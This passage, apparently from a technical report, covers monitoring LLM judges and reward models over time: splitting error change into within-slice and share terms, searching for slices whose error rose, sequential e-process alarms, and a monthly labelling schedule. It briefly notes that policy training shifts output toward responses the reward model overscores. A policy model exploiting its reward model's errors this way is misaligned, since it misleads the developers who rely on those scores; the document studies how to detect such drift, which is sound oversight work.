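Average error can also change because the policy produces more of some kinds of output, even if the judge is as accurate as before on each kind. Suppose the slices don't overlap and together cover all the data. Let $w_k$ be the share of slice $k$ and $e_k$ the judge's error rate on it, so that the average error is $E = \sum_k w_k e_k$. With 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, each slice's contribution changes by

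$$w_k^1 e_k^1 - w_k^0 e_k^0 = \bar w_k\,(e_k^1 - e_k^0) + \bar e_k\,(w_k^1 - w_k^0),$$

where a bar marks the average of the two periods. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left. Adding up the slices gives

$$\Delta E = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar w_k\,\Delta e_k}_{\text{change within slices}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (\bar e_k - \bar E)\,\Delta w_k}_{\text{change in shares}} .$$

Subtracting $\bar E$ doesn't change the total, because the changes in shares sum to zero. It makes the terms easier to interpret, since a growing slice now counts as raising the average only if its error rate is above average.

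In the following example the judge's average error is 12% in both periods. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Responses | Share | Error rate | Within slice | From shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with headings and lists | 20% → 40% | 20% → 24% | +1.20 | +2.00 |
| Plain prose | 60% → 50% | 8% → 3% | −2.75 | +0.65 |
| Refusals | 20% → 10% | 16% → 9% | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| All | 100% | 12% → 12% | −2.60 | +2.60 |

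The judge became more accurate on prose and refusals, but the policy shifted towards long formatted responses, where the judge does worst. Errors on those responses rose from 40 to 96 per 1,000 outputs, although the average error rate didn't change. The slices' shares of outputs also changed, unlike in the earlier example of a hidden slice, so checking only each slice's error rate would understate the problem.

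Training a policy on a fixed set of prompts leaves the shares of prompt slices unchanged but can greatly change the shares of response slices. The exponential reweighting described earlier, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses, increases the share of responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the share term tends to be positive.

The share term can't come from a change in the judge, as long as slice membership doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. The within-slice term can come from a change in the judge or the policy, and rescoring stored outputs from each slice separates the two. The within-slice term also depends on how finely the investigator divides the data. Suppose the judge's error rate stays at 50% on formatted responses with tables and 15% on those without. If the share of formatted responses with tables rises from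 14% to 26%, the error rate for the whole formatted slice rises from 20% to 24%.

### Searching for changes instead of errors

An ordinary search on the new period's data returns the slices with the highest error rates, including those whose error rates were already high. A slice that stays at 30% would rank above one that has risen from 5% to 20%. To find the second slice, the investigator has to search by the change in error rate.

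Tracking slices is simplest when the old and new judges have scored the same outputs. Chung and colleagues suggest running Slice Finder on the new model's loss minus the old model's before switching models, though they didn't test this use. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the difference is +1 for a new error, −1 for a corrected one and 0 otherwise. When only two verdicts are possible, the difference can be nonzero only where the judges disagree, so people need to label only those outputs. If the judges disagree on 6% of 5,000 outputs, 300 labels are enough to compute the difference for all 5,000.

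McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judges, can show whether new errors outnumber corrected ones by more than chance would explain. If a slice chosen in advance has 14 new errors and 4 corrected ones, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. If the search found the slice, the test needs new data.

Comparing two checkpoints of a policy is harder than comparing two versions of a judge, because the checkpoints write different responses. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the investigator can subtract the judge's error on one response from its error on the other for each prompt, then look for slices of prompts where the error changed. This doesn't work for slices of responses, because a response from one checkpoint has no matching response from the other.

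*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that doesn't need pairs. It compares a fixed model's performance in two settings, such as two hospitals. To apply it to a judge, the investigator would train two small models to predict the judge's errors from the outputs' embeddings, one on data from the old period and one on data from the new. The candidate slice is the set of outputs for which the second model's predicted error exceeds the first's by more than a chosen tolerance. The investigator would then use a separate part of the data to test whether error on that slice has risen. SHIFT also has a test for slices that got worse because their mix of inputs changed, as in the tables example above.

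Singh, Xia and colleagues tested SHIFT mainly on tabular data, with one example on embeddings of online comments. They did not test it on judges. SHIFT also needs a lot of labels. In one simulation with 8,000 items from each setting, it detected a shift confined to a subgroup only 56% of the time.

The search needs reference labels from both periods, because without old labels the investigator can't tell a new failure from an old one. If only the new labels are missing, the investigator can apply the old error rates to the new slice shares, but this assumes that nothing changed within the slices. For unpaired outputs, the difference between two error rates is also less certain than either rate. With 92 labels per period and an error rate near 20%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for each rate and about 6 for the difference.

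The two sets of labels must follow the same rules, or a change in the instructions to annotators will look like a change in the judge. Singh, Xia and colleagues met a similar problem with a model that predicts hospital readmissions, whose accuracy in one subgroup fell by 15.4 points when it moved to a second hospital. SHIFT pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals' data recorded differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, the drop from the change in inputs was no longer significant. For a judge, current annotators can relabel some old outputs, mixed in with new ones so that the annotators can't tell which are which.

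### Fixed lists and repeated searches

The simplest way to follow slices over time is to fix a list of them and measure the same ones every month. In Li's experiments, when quality fell on only one topic and one scoring criterion, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the stronger of two judges scored 30% of outputs. A monitor that followed each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates. However, the list has to include the affected slice, and it can't include a failure that appeared after the list was written.

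A new search each month can find such failures, but its results aren't comparable from month to month because cluster boundaries move and a sparse autoencoder retrained on new outputs may learn different features. Selecting the worst cluster also creates false improvements. In the earlier example with 50 clusters, the worst cluster's error rate of about 35% was due to chance and would probably fall to around 20% the next month. A developer who had changed the judge's prompt in between might wrongly attribute the drop to the new prompt.

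An investigator can avoid this by adding a newly found slice to the fixed list only after testing it on separate labels, and by starting its trend from that test. The investigator can then check whether the failure is new by applying the frozen rule to old outputs and labelling a sample of the matches.

### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

Testing one slice every week produces false alarms, just as testing many slices once does. Li simulated streams of scores in which nothing had changed and applied a common practice, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent data whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

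Li uses an e-process instead, which works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. To apply it to a slice with a normal error rate of 20%, start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it after each human label by

$$1 + \lambda\,(x - 0.2),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right. With $\lambda = 1$, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and a correct verdict by 0.8. If the error rate is still 20%, the expected multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. For ten slices, a threshold of 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 5%.

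If the error rate has been 35% from the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.06 per label, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 50 labels and 200 after roughly 90. Detection takes longer if the slice gets worse only after many ordinary labels, because the wealth will have shrunk by then. Li reduces this loss by setting each bet from earlier observations, so bets stay small while nothing seems to change. The normal rate is an estimate, so the investigator should test against a somewhat higher one. Li allows a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

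Li's system uses one group of e-processes to detect a fall in the judge's scores on new outputs and another to track the gap between the judge's scores and human labels on the stored set. It attributes the change to the judge if the stored-set alarm comes first or follows the new-output alarm within a set number of outputs, called the guard window. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system under evaluation.

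Li tested the rule on assistant responses and on summaries, with 60 runs each. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised scores by at most 0.07. With 200 stored items and one rescored for every 5 new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 stored items and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on responses and 4 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but Li notes that this is partly built in, because a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm for falling scores.

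A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowers scores, as a worse system would. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in all 120 on summaries. This works only if the stored-set alarm comes soon enough. In a simulated judge change on responses, with the smaller stored set and a guard window of 50, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

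When both alarms go off within the window, the rule always attributes them to the judge, so a real decline in the policy at the same time could go unnoticed. Li's stored-set process also averages over all items, so a change like Gemma's, with opposite effects on weak and strong proposals, could leave the average almost unchanged. Running a separate e-process for each slice of the stored set would address this, though each slice would need enough stored items.

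### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below is an original proposal and assumes 600 human labels a month. Researchers have tested its procedures separately, if at all, and nobody has tested the combination on a judge.

| Use | Labels per month |
|---|---|
| Ten known slices, 30 random items from each | 300 |
| Random sample of all new outputs | 170 |
| Testing newly found slices | 100 |
| Old outputs, relabelled to check the annotators | 30 |

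The judge also rescores the stored set every week, which takes no human labels. If the scores change, the developer has the new judge and, if it is still available, the old one score the same recent outputs, and moves some of that month's labels to the items on which they disagree. Every known slice then needs a new baseline. The same applies when a developer retrains a reward model to keep up with the policy, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends at intervals during training.

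Labels for the known slices are the input to the e-processes. With ten slices and 30 labels per slice each month, detecting a rise from 20% to 35% takes about three months. With five slices and 60 labels each, it would take about six weeks. Shen and colleagues divide labels either in proportion to each group's size or with extra labels for groups where the labels are more uncertain, which suits their aim of estimating a single overall failure rate. Equal numbers work better for tracking small slices, because a proportional division would give a slice with 1% of the outputs only about 6 of the 600 labels.

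The random sample is the only part that can reveal a failure nobody expected. Every three months it provides 510 labels for a new search. A slice with 5% of the outputs would have about 26 of these labels and a slice with 1% would have about 5, so the search will miss most small failures. The investigator can find more candidates without more human labels by searching the whole log for slices where a frozen anchor judge disagrees with the current judge, but this won't reveal errors that both judges make.

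The 300 labels set aside each quarter for testing are enough for about three candidate slices. If the four searches in a year share a false-alarm limit of 5%, each search gets 1.25%, or about 0.4% for each of three candidates. At that limit, a slice with a true error rate of 35%, against a normal rate of 20%, needs about 95 labels for an 80% chance of confirmation. Tests of the known slices have a separate 5% limit, so the chance of any false alarm in a year is at most about 10%. Slices that pass join the fixed list, and the investigator can make room for them by dropping slices that have stayed at the normal rate for a long time.
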